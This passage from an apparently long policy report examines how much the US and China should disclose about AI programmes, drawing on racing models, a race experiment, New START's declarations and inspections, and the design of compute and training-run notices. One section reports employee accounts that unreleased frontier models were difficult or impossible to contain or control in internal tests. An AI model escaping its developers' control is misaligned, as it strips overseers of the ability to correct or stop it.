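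Governments would find it harder to arrange a confidential channel than companies would. Ding's channel works because the rival does not see the report, but a rival government may be one of the defenders that needs it. If Washington privately warns Beijing about a flaw in software that Chinese hospitals use, Beijing learns as much about American progress as it would from a press release. Washington might do better to warn the software's maker, which can fix the flaw for everyone.

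### How quickly each side learns that the other has stopped

Openness can also show a rival that its competitor has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms developing a technology that could cause a disaster and end both firms' profits. They suggest the model may also apply to countries. Each firm would prefer to stop if the other did. Stopping is permanent, the risk ends once both have stopped, and each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay.

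Slow detection can prolong a race. A firm that stops first falls behind its rival, and the danger continues until the rival learns of this and stops too. If the average delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both may race until disaster strikes. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, with time measured in years, this requires an average delay of more than 15 years, provided that each firm is sure the other is rational. Firms with that certainty can therefore stop racing even when detection is very slow.

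The results change when each firm suspects the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. Suppose each sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. This counts as intermediate trust in the example because a year of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster. The table gives the value of each course of action, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, as a multiple of the firm's current annual profit.

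| What the firm does | Average delay of 40 months | Average delay of 12 months | Average delay of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races forever | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Stops on an agreed date, when a willing rival also stops | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Races past that date until it learns that the rival has stopped | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| Stops first, hoping that the rival will follow | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.20 |

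With a 40-month delay, a firm does better to stop on the agreed date than to wait for proof, because waiting means years at risk of disaster. With a 12-month delay, waiting is better, so both firms wait, neither stops, and the proof never comes. Stopping first at that delay would leave a firm worse off than racing forever. With a six-month delay, stopping first is better than racing, because a willing rival will soon follow.

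In this example, cutting the average detection delay below about 28 months undermines early stopping, and cutting it below about seven months makes early stopping possible again, though not certain. With a six-month delay, two willing firms in the model could still race forever up to about 90% of the time. Even instant detection lowers that upper limit only to about 30%.

This hazard is real but narrow. With the same inputs, faster detection creates it only if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is willing to stop is between about 7% and 12%. If the firms think the chance is higher, then as detection gets faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the option of waiting for proof undermines the agreed date. If they think it is lower, they would not have stopped on an agreed date anyway. The example also assumes that stopping is permanent, whereas governments could end a pause.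 A restraint agreement between deeply suspicious governments should still specify who stops first, rather than rely on better monitoring to persuade both to stop on the same day.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), considers firms that can slow down and speed up again, and that learn of a rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model. At intermediate levels of disaster risk, mutual restraint lasts only if the lag before deployment is short enough. A government that keeps quiet about unreleased models to avoid provoking its rival may therefore make restraint harder to sustain.

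### A race played by volunteers

All these models assume that players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people race online in pairs, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The player who had gone further at the end won a prize. But each Unsafe choice raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

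The data supported neither of the hypotheses Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. People facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than people facing 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

The researchers then explored 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor of whether a participant chose Unsafe. For a participant who had just played Safe in a level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 83% higher if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, but this evidence is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant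 when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their analysis does not isolate cause and effect.

The experiment does not test transparency, because every participant could see the opponent's last move, accumulated risk and progress. A test would have to hide these from some pairs and compare the results. The experiment does suggest that people may copy an opponent they see cutting corners, so a government that truthfully reports cutting corners on safety may find its rival doing the same.

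### The unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI

In November 2026, candour about American AI could easily have raised fear. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased ones were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

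A full and honest American declaration, like Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's internal models, would have shown the Chinese government that it was further behind than public products suggested. It would also have shown that the more advanced American models were hard to control. Beijing would have raced or held back depending on which of these worried it more. In Ding's model, proof of danger makes acceleration less attractive and a sign of progress makes it more attractive. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a high enough risk of disaster sustains restraint even when firms hide their models for a long time. A frightening disclosure can therefore encourage restraint if it makes the rival more afraid of the technology than of losing the race.

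*The Closing Window* (2026), which proposes a system for restraining advanced AI, recommends that the United States and China exchange updates on their internal capabilities. The updates would help each government judge whether the other was approaching catastrophically dangerous systems, and therefore when both should stop. This is the best argument for sharing bad news, and it is more persuasive if the two governments have already agreed how to respond. Otherwise each will decide alone, and racing may be the quickest response available.

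Silence would not have kept Beijing ignorant for long. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. After the Axios article, Chinese officials could also read anonymous accounts of models that nobody could control. Their fears might then have exceeded the truth, and an accurate statement of what the models could and could not do would have calmed them. Anthropic's reply to Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" would not have reassured them much, but they might have taken some comfort from its specific disclosure that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

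### What to keep back, or say only in private

Before disclosing a fact about its programme, a government can run through the following checks.

- Compare the fact with what the rival believes today, including anything it has learned from leaks. If the truth is more alarming, do not publish it just to seem open. Share it privately if the two governments have a plan for responding to it together.
- Work out whether the fact would show that the two sides are nearly level. If a small lead could settle the race, a broad range is safer than an exact figure.
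- Separate evidence of danger from evidence of progress. Send the evidence of danger to the people who can fix the problem, without test scores, and where possible through a channel that the rival cannot watch.
- Keep back methods that a rival could copy. News that a method has solved a hard problem may be enough to start a rival working on it, even without the details.
- Use a private channel to the rival government when the main worry is how legislators, the armed forces or the press would react. This does not hide the fact from the rival, so it is no protection if the rival government itself is likely to speed up.
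- Do not hide facts that the other side needs in order to see that restraint is holding, such as whether a large training run has started. If the rival cannot be trusted with the details, let outside evaluators see them.
- Decide what to leave out before regular data exchanges begin. If a figure that has appeared every quarter suddenly disappears, the rival will probably assume the worst.

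## What the START treaties disclosed, and what inspectors checked

From 1994 to 2023, with one short gap, the United States and Russia regularly told each other how many long-range nuclear weapons they had and where they kept them. They did so under two treaties. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, took effect in 1994 and lasted 15 years. New START took effect on 5 February 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026. The declarations were legally binding, and each side used the other's figures as a baseline for catching it cheating. They also settled some fears, and people often describe them as reassurance.

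Both treaties capped strategic weapons, which are mainly intercontinental missiles on land, missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. START I limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026). A missile counts as deployed when it is in its launcher. New START lowered the limits to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads, and allowed each side no more than 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not (*Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*). Both countries met these limits by the February 2018 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*.

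### One reporting cycle

Under New START the two governments exchanged diagrams of their bases within 45 days of signing, and a full set of data within 45 days of the treaty taking effect. The data covered the numbers, types and locations of all the missiles, launchers and bombers under the treaty. Every six months each side sent an update, which included the number of warheads on deployed missiles at each base.

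Between updates, the two sides notified each other of changes. If Russia built a new solid-fuelled intercontinental missile, it had to tell the United States 48 hours before the missile left the factory, so that American satellites could look for it. From then on the missile counted under the treaty. It carried a unique identifier, a number that appeared in notifications and inspectors could check. It could spend no more than 30 days in transit between sites. Russia sent another notification when the missile entered a launcher, left for repair or went to be destroyed. The U.S. Department of Defense has published the standard form for these notifications, which has numbered fields for the type of item, the place of the change and the identifier. Notifications went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices in the two capitals.

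The two sides also exchanged telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. START I assigned a standard number of warheads to each type of missile, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that the Americans needed telemetry to check those numbers. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, so telemetry was no longer needed for that purpose. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites US Defense Secretary Robert Gates's view that the United States did not need it to monitor compliance. The two governments still agreed to exchange data on an equal number of launches, up to five a year.

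Inspectors then compared a sample of the weapons with the declared figures. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten of these, called Type One, were at bases with deployed weapons. The other eight, called Type Two, were at places such as storage sites and bases that the other side said it had closed. In a Type One inspection of a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile before the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, but the inspectors still had to be able to count them.

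| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers, each side | 1,600 | 700 |
| Warheads, each side | 6,000, using a standard number for each type of missile | 1,550, using the actual number on each missile and one for each bomber |
| Short-notice inspections a year, each side | 28 | 18 |
| Unique identifiers | Missiles for mobile launchers | Every missile and heavy bomber |
| Missile factories | Permanent monitors at some plants | Notice before a solid-fuelled missile left |
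| Telemetry | Almost every test flight | Up to five launches a year |

The quota fell from 28 to 18 partly because a Type One inspection covered what had taken two inspections under START I. Each side used all 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* reports that the two sides had carried out 328 inspections by 2021, about as many as the quotas allowed up to the spring of 2020, when the pandemic stopped the visits. Both sides kept sending notifications after that, bringing the total to 23,609 by 7 April 2022, an average of nearly six a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*.

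Even a sample of ten missiles a year could expose large-scale cheating. If a country with 450 deployed missiles secretly put three extra warheads on 45 of them, it would add 135 warheads, or about 9% of the treaty limit. Inspectors who chose ten missiles at random in a year would have a 65% chance of picking at least one overloaded missile. If the country overloaded only nine missiles, adding 27 warheads, the chance would fall to 18%. A government could therefore hope to get away with a small violation, which would gain it little, but a large one would carry a serious risk of detection. The hosts had to declare a warhead count for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would choose, so they could not correct a false count in time.

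### Which fears the figures could settle

The START data could resolve concerns about the number, location and type of weapons. An American official who suspected that Russia had moved missiles to a new base could check the latest notification and a satellite photograph. The number of warheads was the most important information, because satellite photographs could not show it. If a country has 300 missiles that can each carry one to six warheads, an observer who counts every missile correctly still knows only that they carry between 300 and 1,800 warheads. A declaration gave a specific number, and inspections gave the other side a reason to believe it.

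The data exchanges did not reveal intentions. In the exchange that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia declared 1,474 deployed warheads, below the limit. Washington could tell from the figure that Russia was not secretly expanding its deployed strategic force, but not what Moscow would do in Ukraine or whether it would use a nuclear weapon there.

The data also left out whole stocks of weapons. New START did not limit or track warheads that a country had taken off its missiles and put in storage. It did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many. Inspectors could visit only sites that the other side had declared, currently or previously, so each country had to rely on satellites and spies to find a secret missile base. Mayhew and colleagues explain that the negotiators of such treaties accepted leaving out stored warheads because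 they were trying to prevent a surprise attack, and stored warheads can't be used in one.

The treaty also revealed little about future plans. Each side could modernise its forces and choose its own mix of weapons, and 48 hours' notice that a missile was leaving a factory did not show how many the factory would build the next year. A side that developed a new type of missile had to exhibit it to the other, but this happened years after it had decided to build the missile.

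Most of this openness was compliance verification in the sense used here. The stated purpose of inspections under New START was to confirm the accuracy of the declared data and verify compliance. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* similarly describes monitoring under START I as a way to confirm that forces were within the limits and to detect and deter violations. The openness did provide reassurance, largely because inspectors checked the data. Russia's figure of 1,474 was believable because American inspectors had spent nine years counting warheads on missiles they chose.

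Some provisions were aimed more directly at reassurance. One was the exchange of telemetry under New START, since the Americans did not need it to check compliance with the limits. Another was Article VIII, which required a government about to do something ambiguous to take steps to maintain confidence in the treaty. The government could, for example, explain in advance why it was raising the readiness of its forces, "to preclude the possibility of misinterpretation of its actions". Article VIII would have been a poor tool for catching a cheat, because the government itself decided whether its actions were ambiguous.

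The purest case of reassurance was a separate agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1988. Each promised to give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, stating the planned date, launch area and impact area. The agreement did not limit the number of launches. It addressed the danger that a government might mistake a test for the start of an attack. The notice was easy to believe because the other side could check it against the launch its early-warning satellites detected.

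### What Russia stopped in 2023

Inspections were due to resume after the pandemic, but in August 2022 Russia refused to admit American inspectors. In January 2023 the United States formally found Russia in breach of the treaty. The next month President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, and on 28 February Russia stopped sending data and notifications. Russia did not withdraw from the treaty, which would have required three months' notice. It said it would still observe the numerical limits and keep giving notice of launches under the 1988 agreement.

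The United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid and responded in stages. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) says that the United States withheld the data update due in March 2023 and, from 1 June, notifications of changes to its missiles and launchers. NTI's history of the treaty, *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, adds that the United States stopped providing telemetry and suspended Russian inspections. The United States described these measures as lawful countermeasures. Like Russia, it said it would continue to give launch notices, and it said it would stay within the limits as long as Russia did.

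| Practice | Russia | United States | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Suspended in response | Verification |
| Six-monthly data | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Withheld from March 2023 | Both |
| Notifications of movements and changes | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Withheld from 1 June 2023 | Both |
| Telemetry | Stopped | Stopped | Mostly reassurance |
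| Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Promised to continue | Promised to continue | Reassurance |
| Numerical limits | Promised to observe | Promised to observe while Russia did | The rule itself |

Russia's suspension of New START partly separated reassurance from verification. The launch notices could continue because they came under a separate agreement that had no inspections. The State Department's report covers only duties under New START, so it does not show how faithfully Russia kept its promise about launches. The six-monthly data had served both reassurance and verification, and both suffered when Russia stopped providing the data over disputes about inspections and American policy on Ukraine.

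In its assessment of 2024, the State Department could still say with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits. But Russia's last update had put it close to the limit of 1,550 warheads, and American officials thought that it "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of the year. They could not certify that Russia was complying, but they judged that its violations did not threaten American national security.

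Satellites could still watch missile silos, submarine ports and bomber bases, so a large build-up would have been hard to hide. But without declarations and inspections, the Americans had lost their baseline for the number of warheads on each missile. They had also lost the notifications that helped them follow small changes, such as the removal of a submarine's missiles before a long refit. The U.S. State Department concedes that restoring all these measures would still have left some uncertainty about the number of warheads.

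Russia lost the same kind of information about American forces, though it could still read in the same public report that the United States had eliminated six Minuteman III missiles in 2024. Moscow disclosed much less. In December 2024 it repeated that it intended to keep to the limits, but it declined to discuss American concerns or to provide information that might ease them. The promise may have been sincere, but the Americans could not tell from it whether Russia was, say, 30 warheads over the limit. The treaty's commission for resolving such questions might have helped, but Russia refused to convene it.

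### Since the treaty expired

Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time after the treaty ended. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), published in Moscow six months after the expiry, reports that Washington showed no interest and said it wanted a better agreement that included China. According to Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), the two sides reportedly had an informal understanding in February that neither would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. By August, Kommersant's source said no dialogue was under way and Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

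When New START expired, its protections for satellite monitoring lapsed along with its limits. Each side had promised not to interfere with the other's satellites when they were checking compliance, and not to hide its forces from them. Those promises had survived on paper throughout the suspension. Each government can still watch the other from space, but without the treaty's protections.

On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their declaration contains no figures and no commitment to exchange any (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders announced no arms control talks and set no timetable, and that Putin said the statement would not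 force countries to comply. Such a dialogue could restore some reassurance, for example by bringing China into an exchange of launch notices with the other two, but Washington would not learn from it how many warheads are on a Russian missile.

### From missiles to chips

Some of START's methods would work for AI chips. A government could declare its chips by site, give each a unique identifier, update the figures every six months and let inspectors check a sample. If 1% of the chips on a list of 400,000 were not at their declared sites, inspectors would need to check only 300 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. New START's secrecy rules would also be useful. They let governments publish their totals but kept site coordinates, identifiers and site diagrams confidential unless both governments agreed to release them. Companies would probably want at least that much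 protection for their data centres.

Notifications would need a different design for chips. The two countries sent about 2,100 notifications a year for roughly 1,600 launchers and bombers. At that rate, a state with 400,000 chips would send about 530,000 a year, or more than 1,400 a day. It would have to report chips by shipment or building instead, so inspectors would have a less exact record to compare with what they found.

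START also followed each weapon from the factory to its destruction, which Mayhew and colleagues call the lifecycle principle. This was practical because each government controlled its own missile factories and armed forces. New START also banned the two sides from basing strategic weapons abroad or transferring them to other countries. By contrast, private companies buy AI chips from Taiwan, resell them and rent them out across borders. A Chinese company can train a model on chips in a third country, and a declaration of all the chips in China would not include them. Even a government whose companies report to it might be missing information without realizing it.

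Dual use is a harder problem. A missile in a silo has one purpose, so a rival learns most of what it needs to know by counting it. Bombers can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so New START required bombers equipped for nuclear weapons to look different from others of the same type, so that a rival could tell them apart by satellite or inspection. A chip looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model, and it can switch from one to the other without anyone touching it, so a chip count doesn't show what the chips are being used for.

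Requiring notice of training runs without capping their size, as in Daley's example, would resemble the launch notices of 1988. But launches are visible from space, so each side could notice a false or missing warning. Outsiders have no comparable way to detect a training run.

It would also be risky for an AI agreement to leave out stored chips, as START left out stored warheads. Leaving out the warheads made sense when the main fear was an attack that might arrive within half an hour. An AI breakout could take months, as in the earlier example where a state needed 145 days to reach a dangerous capability. A state with 100,000 chips in a warehouse might have time to install and use them in that period, so a rival would have good reason to want stored chips on the list.

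## Choosing what to declare about compute and training runs

A government that agrees to declare its AI compute could honestly report several different totals. It could count every AI chip on its soil, including those still in boxes, or only the chips its companies are running, in any country. If a restraint agreement doesn't specify which chips to count, a rival that compares the declaration with its own intelligence may mistake a difference in definitions for a lie.

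Notifications of training runs need equally careful drafting. A state with more chips can finish a run sooner, so it has to give earlier warning. It therefore makes sense to draft the declaration of chips first.

### Five choices in a compute declaration

Each option in the table answers a different fear and gives away a different secret.

| What the state declares | Fear it answers | Secret it exposes |
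|---|---|---|
| Number of chips of each type | Hidden purchases or smuggling | Suppliers, and the output of domestic chip factories |
| Total computing capacity | A much faster breakout than expected | Little, if rounded |
| Chips that its companies own | A large reserve that the state could requisition | Companies' investments |
| Chips that each developer uses, including rented ones | One laboratory pulling ahead | Contracts between developers and cloud companies |
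| Chips on national territory | A sudden seizure of data centres for a state project | Foreign customers of local data centres |
| Chips under national control anywhere | Training abroad, out of sight | Overseas leases, including any that get round export controls |
| A national total | A larger programme than expected | Little |
| A list of sites | Unexplained data centres, or chips on the move | Targets for spies and missiles |
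| Current stock | A breakout now | Present weakness |
| Planned growth | A build-up that looks like preparation to race | Business strategy, and contracts for power and chips |

Counting chips is easier than measuring their computing capacity, but the count alone can mislead. If a new chip is 2.5 times as fast as an old one, 400,000 new chips can do the work of a million old ones. Epoch AI accounts for this by converting all chips into H100 equivalents based on their peak speeds. An agreement could likewise fix a conversion rate for each type of chip at a stated numerical precision.

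Electrical capacity is easier for outsiders to estimate than compute because they can see power lines and cooling equipment, but it understates growth in compute as chips become more efficient. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. A rival that scaled up OpenAI's 2023 compute of about 100,000 H100 equivalents in proportion would have estimated 950,000. Epoch AI's estimate, which allows for newer chips, is 1.7 million. The best combination is probably a confidential count by type of chip, which inspectors can check, and a rounded public total in H100 equivalents.

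The company that owns a chip may not be the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from its competitor xAI. A declaration that listed chips only by owner would assign these to xAI, although Anthropic decides what they do. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that counting this compute would add about 25% to each developer's total. The developers have no operational control over it, so a rival worried about a secret training run can probably ignore it. The simplest solution is to list each block of chips once, with its owner, operator and main user.

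The choice between declaring chips by territory and by control matters most for states whose companies work abroad. Suppose a country has 400,000 chips on its soil, of which foreign companies rent 50,000, and its own companies rent another 150,000 overseas. It has 400,000 chips by territory and 500,000 by control. A rival that fears a government takeover of data centres needs the territorial figure, because that is roughly what the government could seize, while a rival that fears offshore training needs the figure for control. A declaration should give both figures and mark the overlap, or the 150,000 chips overseas will be counted in both the host's declaration and the tenant's. If the host has not joined the agreement, the tenant's government will be the only one to declare those chips, and the rival will lose a useful cross-check.

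As a compromise between a full list of sites and a single total, a state could publish its total, the number of sites above a certain size, and the capacity of its largest connected cluster, and give the addresses only to inspectors. The largest cluster is worth reporting separately because breakout speed depends on how many chips can work on one model. Naming the best-known sites publicly would reveal much more about some companies than others. At the end of 2025, xAI had about 550,000 of its 600,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents at two data centres in Memphis. Anthropic's best-known campus, which belongs to Amazon, held about 500,000, probably half of Anthropic's total or less.

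A declaration of current stock goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, a six-month-old figure is 42% below the true one. START's schedule would often leave figures that old, while monthly updates would keep the gap under 10%. The declaration should also cover chips that have arrived but are not yet running. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million would have been running if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six.

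Deciding whether to declare planned growth is harder. A rival that sees a huge data centre going up during a pause may conclude that the other side is preparing to end the pause, so announcing construction early can prevent alarm. But the plans themselves may alarm rivals. OpenAI, for example, internally forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, at least five times what it had in 2025. Companies also guard such plans closely. A reasonable compromise is to declare a range for growth over the next twelve months, with a duty to explain any growth above it.

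### What the laboratories' own figures would miss

Collecting figures only from the leading AI laboratories would leave out a lot, according to Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, though it would be simpler because there are so few of them.

| Holder | Millions of H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | 1 or more |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Google, whole company | About 4 running |
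| Meta, whole company | About 2.3 owned |
| World, running | 12 to 16 |
| World, sold | About 20 |

Epoch AI's figures for individual laboratories are tentative, and it assumes as a first guess that the laboratories inside Google and Meta have about half of their parent companies' compute. On that basis, the five laboratories had roughly 6.5 million of the 16 million H100 equivalents running, and a declaration limited to them would omit 9.5 million. Smaller developers, companies that serve openly available models, and users of AI in biology, robotics and image generation probably hold much of the rest. Nobody could put all of the omitted chips on one job, but 1% of them could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

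All five laboratories are also American, so their figures would tell Washington nothing about China.

The laboratories' share may grow. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading developers start with 20% of the world's compute and expand a third faster than everyone else, which gives them about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Even then, a government planning to cheat would look for chips outside its best-known companies. Anyone who operates a data centre above a certain size, including cloud companies, should therefore have to report. If the threshold were 1,000 chips per site, a cheat would have to spread 100,000 chips across more than 100 sites to stay below it.

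### How much warning a notification gives

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation, which means that they sustain 40% of their peak speed. Together they perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A million chips would take just under three days.

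Suppose an agreement requires states to report any run above 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days of its start. The developer with 100,000 chips could finish one such run a day before the notice was due, and a developer with a million chips could finish ten in the same time. In both cases, the rival might not learn of the training until the model already existed.

Giving notice 30 days before a run starts works much better. The rival would have 59 days from the notice to the end of the run with 100,000 chips, and 33 days with a million. But the developer with a million chips would have to fix its plans a month before a three-day run. Developers often change or restart their runs, so they might protect themselves by giving notice of every run they could conceivably do, leaving the rival with little idea which ones would actually happen.

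The right notice period depends on how long the rival needs to respond. If the rival needs *R* days to consult, decide and act, and the fastest run takes *D* days, the notice has to arrive at least *R* − *D* days before the run starts. A government that needs 45 days to respond would want 16 days' notice from a state with 100,000 chips and 42 from a state with a million. Since *D* shrinks as the stock of chips grows, the agreement should tie the notice period to the latest compute declaration.

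Developers cannot give notice of a run before they have decided on it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) infer from limited public information that developers are typically sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the main training begins. The EU's AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify once they know they will cross it. A developer that knows one week ahead and uses the full two weeks will give notice a week after training starts. By then, the run on 100,000 chips will be a quarter complete, and the run on a million chips will have been over for four days.

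Erben and colleagues recommend a first notice when the developer makes its final decision on allocating compute, which they estimate is three to four weeks before training. A fuller report would follow when training ends, and another when the model is final. They concede that the first notice has limited value for judging risk because the model does not exist yet. This matters less between rivals, because the early notice gives them time and contains no test results that might push them to speed up.

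An agreement also needs a substitute for the start date, because some developers train their models almost continuously. It could require notice whenever a developer reserves enough chips, for long enough, to take a model over the threshold. Reserving the chips leaves a record even when the training has no clear beginning.

### Where to set the threshold

A reporting threshold that covers one country's leading companies may miss the other's. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the latest models from DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, fell below 10²⁶ FLOP, while recent models from OpenAI and xAI exceeded it by outside estimates. If the two governments had agreed to report only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the United States would have reported runs by its leading companies and received no reports about DeepSeek. American officials might then have suspected cheating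 even though China was following the rule.

A lower compute threshold means more declarations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reported that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, and two exceeded 10²⁶. It forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment and the number of developers.

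Both forecasts assumed that compute would keep growing rapidly. Anthropic's later statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP suggests that some frontier developers have departed from that trend. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore produce a growing number of notices and still miss some of the most capable models.

Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their argument is weaker for an agreement between rivals. A regulator has to examine the models it is notified about, which takes scarce experts. A rival government mainly has to read the notices, and even 300 of them over several years would be far fewer than the 2,100 a year under New START. A starting threshold of 10²⁵ seems manageable and has a better chance than 10²⁶ of covering both sides' leading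 developers.

### What to count

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model with little extra compute. An Epoch AI article written with policy researchers from Google DeepMind compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably made by giving GPT-4o further training in reasoning. The score on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, although the reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used for GPT-4o's original training. Kumar and Manning estimate that the original training used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the reasoning training would have raised the total to no more than about 4.2 × 10²⁵. A rule based only on total compute would therefore have treated the two models as nearly the same, despite the difference in their scores.

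Developers should count reinforcement learning towards a model's total training compute and also report it separately. If a developer has already trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, another 2 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning should trigger a notice under a 10²⁵ threshold, even though the second stage is small by itself. Once a model is over the threshold, further training above a fixed amount, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, should require a new notice. The separate figure shows competitors how a developer divides its compute between stages, but reporting it in broad bands would reveal less.

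Distributed runs need a similar rule. If a developer splits a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP equally among three data centres, each performs 8 × 10²⁴, and none crosses a threshold of 10²⁵. So the developer has to add up the compute used for each model across all sites. When the data centres are in different countries, each host government should report its share under a common reference number, so that the others can compare the shares with the developer's total. Developers can also train several smaller models and merge them, so the total should include every component.

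Compute spent on other models may also contribute to a model's capabilities. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. A developer might report a teacher model honestly and then make many students that fall far below the threshold. Models also generate training data for other models. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about a quarter as much compute as the main training. Epoch AI adds that existing rules do not count the compute used for reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

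Erben and colleagues propose counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the numbers inside the finished model, unless the rules specifically exclude it. This is a sensible default because it leaves less to argue about when a new method appears. But they warn that any definition will encourage developers to find methods that obey its wording while defeating its purpose. When a model is distilled from another, it would help if the notice named the teacher model, even if the student's total excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

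Notifications of training runs do not cover heavy use of compute to run a trained model. Even without further training, some models give better answers when they have more compute to work through a problem, and tools such as web search and code execution can let a model do much more. A rival may therefore reasonably fear a laboratory that uses 100,000 chips to run its best model as a team of AI researchers.

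The compute declaration is a better place to deal with this. Each large developer could report what share of its compute goes to training, to outside customers and to its own research. An agreement could also require notice when internal research use exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, a threshold the 100,000 chips in the example would just about reach. The weak point is that a company could hide internal use by setting up a subsidiary and calling it a customer. Competitors would also learn from the figures how fast a company was automating its own research.

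### What to put in the notice

Erben and colleagues recommend that notices to a regulator include the length of the run, the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, and basic facts about the model's design. The regulator can then estimate the total number of operations either by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, or from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For common designs, the second method gives about six operations per adjustable number in the model for every word fragment of training data.

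A rival government should not receive details of the model's size and training data. Combined with a released model's performance, those details would help it work out why the training was efficient and copy the method. The hardware figures are enough for it to judge the scale of the run. The developer's own government can keep the details of size and data to check whether the hardware figures are true.

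A notice to a rival might contain:

- the name of the developer and the government responsible for it;
- the planned start and end of the run, within a few days;
- the number and type of chips, with their locations in an annex for inspectors;
- the expected total in a band, such as 1 to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP;
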